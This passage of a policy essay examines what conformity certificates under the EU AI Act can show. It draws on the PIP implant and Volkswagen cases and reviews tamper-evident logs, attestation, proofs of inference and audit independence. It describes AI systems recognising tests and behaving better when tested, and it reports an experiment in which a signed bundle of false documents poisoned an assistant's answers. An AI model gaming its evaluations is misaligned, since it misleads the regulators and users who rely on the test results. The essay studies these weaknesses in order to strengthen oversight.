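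deVadoss criticises the Act for not stating how confident anyone should be in a system's conformity or for how long the assessment holds. He is right about confidence. Article 15 of the Act sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. He is only partly right about time. A notified body's certificate expires after at most four or five years, but the declaration of a provider that assesses its own system has no expiry date.

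His proposal would help with premise 1, since a reader would know exactly which configuration the claim covered and when it ended. The supporter could also estimate her chance of being a false match from a published rate, but she could not use that rate to determine whether her own match was false. The penalty works only if somebody other than the club can see what happened at the gates, so premise 4 is also a problem for the proposal.

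### The PIP breast implants

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how much a product can differ from the design that was certified. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the design of PIP's silicone breast implants, which specified a gel from the supplier Nusil. A criminal inquiry established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010.

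About 300,000 women received implants with the cheaper gel, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. About a quarter of the implants later removed had ruptured. Police found that PIP employees hid evidence of the gel before TÜV's annual inspections.

They had time to do so, because TÜV announced all eight of the visits it made between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

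#### What the EU Court decided

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of TÜV. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (case C-219/15) held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical device directive of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. However, if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the body's duty to suspend or withdraw bad certificates would have no practical effect.

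The Court also held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, but this did not automatically give Schmitt a right to compensation. National law decides when a negligent notified body has to pay, even though the directive requires these bodies to carry liability insurance.

#### What the French courts decided

The legal question in France was therefore whether TÜV had seen warning signs. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned an appeal ruling in TÜV's favour and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In a parallel case in February 2021, judges in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought and the implants it had made, and ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but produced about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they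 had checked the purchasing records.

TÜV replied that auditors could not have spotted the fraud so easily, because they would have had to separate one gel from PIP's many other materials, calculate how much each implant needed, and allow for existing stocks. It also cited a report by French health authorities that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. If so, incident statistics would not have revealed the problem early either.

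In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings that TÜV was at fault, but it partly overturned the rulings because the lower courts had contradicted themselves about when the fault began. In the Paris case (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, 2023), the court accepted that by September 2006 the warning signs justified an unannounced visit, which would not have given PIP time to hide its drums of industrial gel. The court also criticised auditors from TÜV's French sister company for playing down the problems they recorded, and noted that this company had become increasingly close to PIP.

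Thirteen women received between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each in compensation under a 2023 appeal ruling, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, list two further decisions from 2024 on the certifier's liability for inspections it should have made.

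#### How well the comparison fits AI

The PIP case strongly supports the weak conclusion, since no patient could have learned from the certificate which gel was in her body. Its support for premise 2, about the provider's control of the evidence, is less clear because the auditors had access to records that contradicted PIP's account but did not compare the number of implants with the amount of gel.

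An AI provider could also change its product after approval and prepare for an announced audit. Annex VII of the Act does not mention unannounced visits, though the old medical device directive expressly allowed them. But Article 44 of the Act, on suspending and withdrawing certificates, closely resembles the rule from which the Court derived the duty to react to evidence, so a court could extend that duty to AI. A notified body might then have to investigate if a journalist sent it records of thirty false matches. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* also discusses what the judgment means for private certification in general.

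AI systems differ from PIP's implants in the evidence they leave. A laboratory can analyse the gel in an implant years after the operation, but a face recognition system at a gate leaves only what its log has kept. PIP also had to deceive its auditors, whereas ordinary, openly made updates can change how AI software behaves after it has been tested. AI is easier to check in one respect, because comparing the hashes of two models takes seconds, while comparing two gels requires a chemist.

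### The Volkswagen emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their approval tests, and the measurements were correct. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised this pattern and switched the exhaust controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the test.

Outsiders discovered the difference when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit on the road, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars met it on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally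 stayed at or below the limit on the road.

Sixteen months later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating with software that let emissions reach up to 40 times the limit. The accusation covered about 480,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes this type of failure in general terms. Better forgery protection would not have flagged the records, because they contained nothing wrong. The failure appeared only in how the product behaved outside the test. The paper concludes that anyone who relies on documents should state what the documents can assure and what has to be measured in use.

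#### In-service checks for cars

The EU accordingly began requiring new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory, starting in September 2017. At first the road limit for nitrogen oxides was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the Commission has since lowered it in steps to 1.1 times.

Approval authorities must also check cars already in use every year, and since 2019 accredited laboratories independent of both the manufacturer and the authority have been able to test them. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The AI Act sets no minimum number of checks, so a market surveillance authority could go a year without testing any face recognition system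 in use.

#### What carries over to AI

Some AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. deVadoss calculates how much this could matter in his example with 400 trials and a maximum failure rate of 5%. A system that really fails 6% of the time should not pass, and if it did not recognise the test, it would pass by luck 0.2% of the time. If it recognised every test case and failed 60% less often as a result, it would pass 74% of the time.

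His remedy is to draw the test cases from real use. The auditor selects them at random in advance and publishes a coded commitment to the selection, which nobody can read yet and the auditor cannot change. The system then handles all cases without any information about which ones were selected, and the auditor evaluates the selected ones afterwards. For the stadium, an auditor could select 400 of the coming season's passages. Someone would then have to identify those 400 people, which could intrude on their privacy more than the original scan did.

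Deliberate cheating like Volkswagen's would be unusual in face recognition. Developers are more likely to repeatedly tune the software on images resembling those in the official test, without meaning to deceive anyone. The result is similar, because the software does well in the test and worse on a rainy evening.

Outsiders would find it much harder to test the stadium software than the researchers did to test cars on the road. The researchers needed only a car, a road and an instrument. The stadium software is not on sale to the public, and an outsider who obtained a copy would still need the club's list and settings. A gas analyser measures nitrogen oxides directly, while a tester can recognise a false match only by knowing who the person is. Cars of the same model behave similarly, so testing one can reveal a problem in all of them, but twelve clubs with different thresholds may have very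 different error rates.

The road tests count against the strong form of premise 4, since the researchers independently observed the cars in use without any of Volkswagen's records. But they measured emission rates on particular routes, not what any one customer's car had emitted on a past journey.

### Replies to the argument

#### A certificate was never meant to reconstruct events

Certifiers can object that certificates were never meant to show what a system did. *SoK* (2026) describes the limits of a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A laboratory examines one version of a product in one configuration, and the certificate is "a snapshot of a fixed version at a point in time". It does not cover the product when an operator runs it in another configuration. A manufacturer can also define the scope to exclude the product's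 most popular features, and the product can then be certified without anyone examining them.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, also gives certificates a limited role. The law sets the minimum, standards turn that minimum into technical specifications, and certifiers check products against those standards. The certificate gives buyers and regulators a useful signal before they choose a product.

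Someone who makes this reply denies none of the premises and accepts the weak conclusion. The reply would settle the matter if everyone read certificates that narrowly, but patients with PIP implants did not. The Cour de cassation found that the CE marking on the implants had created trust even among women outside the EU. A club might likewise answer the supporter's complaint by pointing out that its software is certified, and the argument is still a good objection to that answer.

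#### Auditors and authorities can look at use

Premise 4 is too broad if it means that only the company and the club will ever see the records of use. A notified body can retest certified software during its follow-up audits. A market surveillance authority could establish what happened to the supporter if it acted while the log still existed, and a court might do so too.

This reply is strongest where someone regularly uses these powers. TÜV's repeated audits did not uncover the PIP fraud, and the EU had to impose a minimum number of vehicle checks after the Volkswagen scandal. Notified bodies do not carry out follow-up audits of software that only its provider has assessed, such as the CV-ranking tool.

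When an authority does investigate, the evidence comes from its investigation, and the certificate is background. The supporter benefits only if the authority tells her the result. Premise 4 should therefore be that the provider and deployer keep the records and that an authority can obtain them for as long as they exist. The conclusion stays the same for an outsider who has only the certificate.

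#### A certificate shifts probabilities and sets a standard

The example with 13 and 29 alerts showed that test results can change how likely an error was. A certificate without any numbers can also change that likelihood, because some bad systems will fail the assessment. The size of the change depends on the assessor. Suppose 80% of the systems that providers submit are good, and an assessor passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. About 90% of certified systems will then be good. If the assessor instead passes 80% of the bad ones, the figure is about 83%, barely higher than the 80% among all submitted systems. Nobody can yet estimate these pass rates for AI, because no assessor has a record of decisions under the Act.

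A certificate also gives investigators something to compare the facts with. French inspectors could show that PIP had used the wrong gel because the approved file named the right one. Investigators could interpret the Volkswagen measurements because the law set a limit. In the supporter's case, a log entry with a match threshold of 80 tells little to someone who doesn't know the system. But if the certificate allows only thresholds of 85 or higher, the entry is evidence that the club used the software outside the conditions the assessor accepted.

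This reply is consistent with all four premises, but it shows that the strong conclusion does not follow from them, because an outsider can learn from a certificate what probably happened. The premises still support a narrower conclusion, that a certificate alone cannot establish what a system did on a given occasion and that its error rate applies only if the deployer kept to the tested conditions. Whether the deployer did so is also a fact about use, so the supporter needs the log, or some other record from the gate, before she can rely even on the probability.

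#### Confidentiality makes deep access possible

Defenders of premise 3 argue that a good assessment requires secrecy, because companies would otherwise withhold material from the assessor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, in a 2025 position paper cited by Brundage and colleagues, argue that external evaluators of proprietary AI need "mutual privacy", in which both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions stay secret. The Volkswagen case shows why the test questions need to be secret, since a manufacturer that knows the exact test can build a product to pass it.

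The reply explains why premise 3 is true, but it doesn't make the certificate more informative to outsiders. It also justifies less secrecy than the Act permits. Common Criteria keeps the laboratory's full evaluation report confidential but publishes a certification report and the document defining the product and configuration examined. A notified body could similarly protect the stadium software's model and test images while publishing the tested conditions and the false-alert rate. Customers need that rate to decide how far to trust an alert, even though a company might object that publishing it would help competitors.

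## Evidence that outsiders could check for themselves

Even if the club gives the supporter its log, she can't tell whether somebody has edited it. Several techniques would let her lawyer, a researcher or a court check such evidence without trusting whoever keeps it. The simplest needs only ordinary software and an outsider willing to store a short code.

### Chained logs

In a hash-chained log, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the newest hash depends on every record in the log. Suppose the club sends the newest hash after each match to an outsider, such as a supporters' association or a public authority. An investigator can later recalculate the hashes up to that match from the club's copy of the log. If the result matches the hash the outsider holds, nobody has changed, added or removed anything in that part of the log since the club sent it.

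The chain gives little protection against tampering unless an outsider also holds some of the hashes. A club that kept them all itself could delete an entry, recalculate every later hash and produce a chain with no visible fault.

Suppose the log has an entry for each of the season's 2,000,000 passages through the gates, and an employee deletes 200 of them. Without a lodged fingerprint, an investigator could check the log against the ticket scanners' records. A randomly chosen scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a deleted entry, so checking 500 scans has about a 5% chance of finding one (1 − 0.9999^500). A 95% chance would require about 30,000 scans. With a chain, removing even one entry changes the fingerprint, so comparing it with the lodged one reveals any deletion from the part of the log that the lodged fingerprint covers. If the club lodges a fingerprint after every match,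 the investigator can also tell which match the missing entry came from.

Comparing file sizes would be a poor substitute for comparing hashes. In the register of web pages that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, the hashes of 298 pages changed between readings, but 294 of those pages kept the same number of bytes.

A chain protects a record only once the club has lodged the fingerprint. If the fingerprint goes out at midnight, an employee can delete an entry at half-time and repair the chain without leaving a trace. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, and it preserves false entries, such as a steward's mistaken note that the supporter's alert was a correct match. To expose gaps, Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that an auditor relies on to come with a statement of its scope, covering whether the system completed the observation, which events the record was drawn from,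 and what it leaves out and why. At the stadium, such a statement might reveal that the cameras at one gate were off for twenty minutes.

Permanent records seem to conflict with privacy, because data protection law may require the club to delete the faces in its log. The software can avoid most of this conflict by chaining only the hashes and storing the images separately. The club can then delete an image without breaking the chain, because the hash remains. An investigator would see that a record had existed, but not what was in it. Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest limiting tamper-evidence to the records that an auditor's conclusions depend on.

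A variant called a Merkle tree lets the supporter check her own record without seeing anyone else's. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which the club lodges. To prove that a log of 2,000,000 records contains hers, the club would send her only about 21 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. The computing time is negligible. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that sealed 100,000 records under one signed fingerprint in 97 milliseconds. Even a small company could run such a system, and its customers would not have to build anything.

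### Signed receipts

A receipt given to the affected person at the time of an event can help if the event later goes missing from the log. Beshane's prototype checks a request against a fixed rule, records the decision and returns a digitally signed receipt. The receipt contains the record's number and a hash of the request, so its holder can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

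It also indicates whether the record had reached permanent storage. Many programs announce a decision first and write the log a moment later, which is faster. If the computer crashes in between, the decision has taken effect but the evidence has gone. Beshane measured the cost of waiting on an Apple M4 Pro processor, with four requests in progress at a time:

| When the software answers | Median delay | Decisions per second |
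|---|---|---|
| After deciding, without keeping a record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| After passing a signed record to the operating system | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| After saving the record to permanent storage | 16 milliseconds | about 240 |

A stadium that admits 40,000 people in 90 minutes handles seven or eight a second, so it could easily wait for records to reach permanent storage, but a large online service might not be able to. Running more requests in parallel did not help, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order.

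In the prototype, the receipt goes to the program that asked for the decision. At the stadium, that program would be the club's software, so the club would have to pass the receipt on, perhaps as a code that the steward prints for anyone he turns away. Without an outside witness, a dishonest signer could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people.

Receipts do not prove that a model ran, or ran correctly. An earlier paper on the system also advertised cryptographic proofs, but Beshane acknowledges that this part was a dummy and has removed it.

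#### Authentic data can still be wrong

A valid signature does not show that the contents are true, though people may mistake it for that. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested a small AI assistant that answers questions from signed bundles of documents. Verifying a bundle took about 4.5 milliseconds. When they put false information into a bundle and signed it properly, it passed every check. The assistant then gave no correct answers to 30 questions it had previously answered correctly, and in 14 cases it repeated the planted answer.

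The club's list of banned supporters has the same weakness. If an employee attaches the wrong photograph to a name and the club signs the list, every later check will confirm that the list is authentic. Signatures also don't catch an old list that somebody reinstalls. In the experiment, signatures and hashes alone let through six of nine attacks on the update process. The researchers stopped all nine by also checking version numbers, expiry dates, revocations and compatibility.

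### Hardware attestation

The log may name the certified software even though the club was running something else. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that signs statements about the software it runs:

1. The chip loads the software and the model into a protected area and calculates their hash.
2. It signs the hash with a key that depends on a secret built in by the manufacturer.
3. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.
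4. The software in the protected area signs each output, together with hashes of the input and the model.

If the notified body printed the approved hash on the certificate, the supporter's lawyer could confirm that the certified model had produced the alert on 8 April. The hash could also cover the settings, so that an alert produced at a lower threshold would carry a different hash.

The lawyer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody had broken into the protected area. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied such chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* as a way to verify treaties between rival states. They expect states to be able to get around the chips' protections until researchers make substantial progress on problems such as untrustworthy suppliers. A football club is a far weaker opponent than a state, so the same chip might be good enough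 for a dispute about a stadium ban.

Attestation also covers only what happens inside the chip. If somebody replaced the camera feed with an old recording, the chip would still sign the results. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that attestation proves which code ran, not whether that code behaved correctly.

Protected computing is fast enough for everyday use, and parts of it are commercially available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google's cloud service rents out protected machines and that Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support the feature. The signed statement for each output, which the supporter's lawyer would need most, exists only in research. A club with older computers might also have to replace them.

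### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference provides similar evidence without a trusted chip. Inference means running a trained model on an input, and the proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a provider can prove that it ran a model correctly. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that prevents it from changing the parameters later. When the model runs, the provider also commits to the intermediate results of the calculation. It must then show that these results satisfy a huge set of equations that together describe a correct run.

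Checking each equation would take about as long as running the model, so the verifier uses random challenges. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a claim about a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A provider that started with a wrong total would almost certainly contradict itself. The software usually derives the challenges from a hash of the earlier answers, so anyone can check the proof later.

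These proofs have quickly become cheaper. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. They are for language models on different hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | about 2.6 | under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | about 44 | 135 MiB | No |
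| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4 to 8 MiB | Yes |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | about 111 | 19 MB | Yes |

For Sable, Solberg puts the cost of proving a request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at 6.4 cents. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text, and an ordinary processor can check the proof in 19 seconds.

The fastest systems also have limits. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a passage of text. Attestable's system handles at most about 16,000 tokens, and the company describes its results as alpha-stage, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

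Companies worry that proofs will expose their trade secrets, and some designs can. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the model. He therefore recommends Sable for models that are already public. Zero-knowledge proofs, such as those from FlashProve, convince the verifier without revealing the model's parameters.

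Proofs also require exact arithmetic, but AI models normally round numbers as they calculate, and the results vary slightly between computers. Solberg had to convert each model into a version that uses only whole numbers. The converted Qwen2.5 model chose the same next token as the original in 86% of cases, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A notified body would have to test the converted model, because the proof does not cover the original.

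Checking only part of a model's calculation can save almost all of the computing that a full proof requires. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the whole calculation but reveals only the values along one path through the network. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by zkLLM. However, a single check might miss cheating outside that path, and each proof reveals some of the model's parameters.

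None of these measurements cover face recognition, but face recognition models are usually much smaller than the language models in the table. The club could also limit the computation by proving only the alerts, perhaps about a dozen per match. The supporter would then know that the certified model had matched the image in the log with a photograph on the list, but not whether the image came from the gate that afternoon or whether the photograph was of the right person.

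A proof could show a rejected job applicant that the certified CV software had given her a low score, but it would not show whether the software discriminated against women.

### What commercial AI services offer

The company that sells the CV software might rent its language model from a large AI provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of such services cannot verify which model the provider ran, what numerical precision it used or what hidden instructions it added. If the provider switched to a cheaper model, the company might not notice, and it could not prove to an applicant which model had ranked her.

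Ansari reviewed 20 technical methods for governing AI systems in use, based on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026. For 15 of them, at least one provider already had the basic technology in commercial use. The other five include all three methods that could prove to an outsider which model produced an answer. Ansari expects one of these three, protected hardware, to be ready in about two to three years, and the other two, signed statements for each output and proofs of inference, in five to ten.

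The November results in the table above suggest that the last of these estimates is too pessimistic. Ansari wrote in September that proofs for the largest models were orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use. FlashProve can now produce proofs for a model with 401 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, though with short passages of text.

Anthropic signs the reasoning that a model produces before its answer, and Google also signs requests to use outside tools. These signatures let the provider recognise its own material when a customer sends it back, but a court or an applicant cannot use them to verify the material independently. Ansari called this method ready for use, but a second expert who re-rated seven of the methods was more cautious about it.

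Other records are even weaker. All four providers can link an answer to the documents the model consulted, but the model writes these references itself and nothing protects them against later changes. The CV company could keep its own chained log of what it sent to the provider and what came back, which would at least make later changes to that record detectable.

### Evidence that needs no cooperation

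Every technique so far requires the company or the club to install something. Outsiders can also test a system in use, as researchers did when they measured cars' emissions on the road. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments of leading AI companies already rely on public information and products that anyone can use, and they call this work valuable but insufficient.

#### Testing the gate

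A researcher could recruit 200 volunteers who are not on the club's list and ask each to attend 25 matches, which gives 5,000 passages through the gates. At the certified rate of 1 false alert per 10,000 faces, the volunteers would probably trigger none. If the club had lowered the threshold and the rate had risen to 1 in 1,000, they would expect to trigger about five, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99%. The test could reveal a tenfold increase in the error rate, but it would probably miss a doubling.

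The 5,000 passages are not fully independent, because a volunteer who looks like a banned man may be stopped every time. The test would be better with more volunteers, each attending fewer matches. Volunteers also would not notice an alert that a steward dismissed, so each should ask the club for the personal data it recorded about them.

Volunteers in an outside test can consent to share their age and ethnic origin with the researcher, information the club's log does not contain. The researcher can then compare error rates between groups, if each group is large enough.

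#### Testing with matched pairs

The CV software is easier to test because anyone can apply for a job. A researcher could send employers 400 pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Suppose employers invite only the man in 60 pairs, invite only the woman in 30, and treat both the same in the rest. If the applicant's sex made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

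The result would be strong evidence of discrimination in the hiring process as a whole, but it would not show whether the software or a recruiter was responsible. Invented applications also waste employers' time and may break a job site's rules, so a researcher should get legal advice and send no more than necessary.

#### Records from the people affected

People who have been turned away can easily keep their own evidence by noting the time, the gate and the steward's words, or by photographing the entrance with a phone, which records the time. These records can show that an alert is missing from the log, which a chained log cannot show by itself. If the club failed to log one alert in ten and 30 people had independently noted theirs, the chance that at least one of those 30 alerts was missing from the log would be about 96%.

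Such a collection can help an authority decide what to investigate, but it is a poor basis for estimating error rates. People who feel wronged are more likely to contribute, and those who never learned that software was involved will not contribute at all.

Employees may know about problems that no outside test would find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, unlike most of the technical methods they studied. The programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. If only two engineers in a small company know that a test report is false, both may stay silent.

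### How independent the audit is

Better records do not help much if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems or relies on tools that share the system's faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales, including the one for evidence, and count only the lowest grade. An ordinary certificate for the stadium software might score as follows:

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
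|---|---|---|
| Independence of the auditor | 2 | The notified body is a separate organisation, but the company chooses and pays it |
| Independence of the technical base | 1 to 3 | The notified body may use the company's test tools or its own |
| Independence of the evidence | 1 | The company could have altered its test reports and logs without detection |

The certificate's overall grade is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 on the first scale, but this contradicts their own definition of that grade, which requires auditors to be appointed and paid by someone other than the company they audit. A market surveillance authority acting as the notified body for a police system would qualify for a 3. If the Commission appoints the assessor and the provider pays, the grade falls between 2 and 3.

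The second scale matters more as assessors begin to use AI. If a company drafts its technical documentation with a chatbot and the assessor checks it with the same chatbot, the chatbot may miss the same problems both times. Research also suggests that language models tend to rate text like their own more highly. Adding more AI reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. With correlation ρ, n reviewers are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three.

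A notified body could raise the grade for evidence by running its own tests on its own computers, so that the company could not edit the results. For records of use, it could require a chained log with lodged fingerprints, which earns a 2. The certificate could then reach 2 overall, the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk systems. Software that only its provider has assessed, such as the CV tool, cannot score above 1, because everyone involved works for the same company.

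An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, so a prestigious auditor cannot make up for worthless evidence. But this rule can also rank a more effective audit below a less effective one. Ghanem and Al-Bander used assumed probabilities to calculate how likely different audits were to catch and report the hardest kinds of fault. An internal team with its own tools and the best evidence had about a 52% chance but an overall grade of 1, while an outside audit graded 2 on every scale had a 46% chance. These percentages depend on the assumptions, but they are a good reason to publish all three grades instead of only the lowest.

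### How much the auditor may see

An independent auditor may still see very little of the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the system, some internal information | Obvious faults and gaps in the documentation | $300,000 to $600,000 |
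| 2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, including their parameters, and relevant internal messages | Most attempts to hide something | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate and sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |

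The paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. In January 2026, it described the first level as achievable immediately and the second within months. By its estimate, the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

A notified body that used all its powers under Annex VII could come close to the second level for the stadium software. It could examine the test data, repeat some of the company's tests and return for follow-up audits. But a body satisfied with the company's documents could stay below the first level, which requires auditors to run their own tests. Two certificates with the same wording could therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and the Act does not require either certificate to show how much was done.

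At the second level, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one in use. A similar check at the stadium would detect an update that the company had not reported. The third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. Ordinary certification under the Act does not require this.

These costs would ruin many small companies. The first-level estimate is for an audit of a single, highly advanced general-purpose system, and audits at the higher levels increasingly cover the whole company. Assessing a face recognition product may cost less because its purpose is much narrower. Deep access is still expensive because it takes experts' time, whereas a company can add a chained log to its software once and supply it to every customer. It is therefore more realistic to ask a small provider for better records than for a larger audit.

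Even an auditor who may read every file at the company can end up with poor evidence, because somebody may have rewritten the files. And even at the fourth level, the supporter would have to rely on the auditors' report unless they also gave her something to check, such as proof that her record is in the log.

### What standards could add and what needs legislation

The harmonised standard on logging, which is still a draft, could require software to chain its log entries, record the threshold and the model's hash, and export a fingerprint after each period of use. Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but a biometric provider that didn't would need a notified body to assess its system, and that body could question the quality of its logs.

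A standard for the software does not oblige a club to send the fingerprint to anyone. The company could use its instructions for use to require clubs to lodge a fingerprint after every match. The Act already requires deployers to follow those instructions, so a club that didn't lodge one would be breaking the law. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, due in September 2027, could recommend the same practice.

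Notified bodies could already improve their certificates, because Annex VII prescribes no template. A certificate can include the model's hash, the tested settings and the three grades of independence. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose supplementing the European standards by recording test evidence in OSCAL, a format the US government uses when it approves cloud services. Software could then compare the evidence for different products. The provider would still produce the evidence, and the proposed system covers only the period before sale.

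Attestation and proofs of inference are not ready to be required generally. Few products support them, and a strict rule would favour large companies that can afford new hardware and specialists. A standard could instead accept them as one way to show which model was in use. This would give companies a reason to try them without excluding anyone.

Only legislators could give the supporter a right to a receipt when the software flags her, or require the club to keep the record once she complains. Only they could give researchers a right to test certified systems, set a minimum number of field tests by authorities, or ban providers from choosing and paying their own assessors. Legislators could also let a court presume that an alert was false if the supporter has a receipt for the record but the club cannot produce it. Product liability law already contains a similar presumption against manufacturers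 that fail to disclose evidence.
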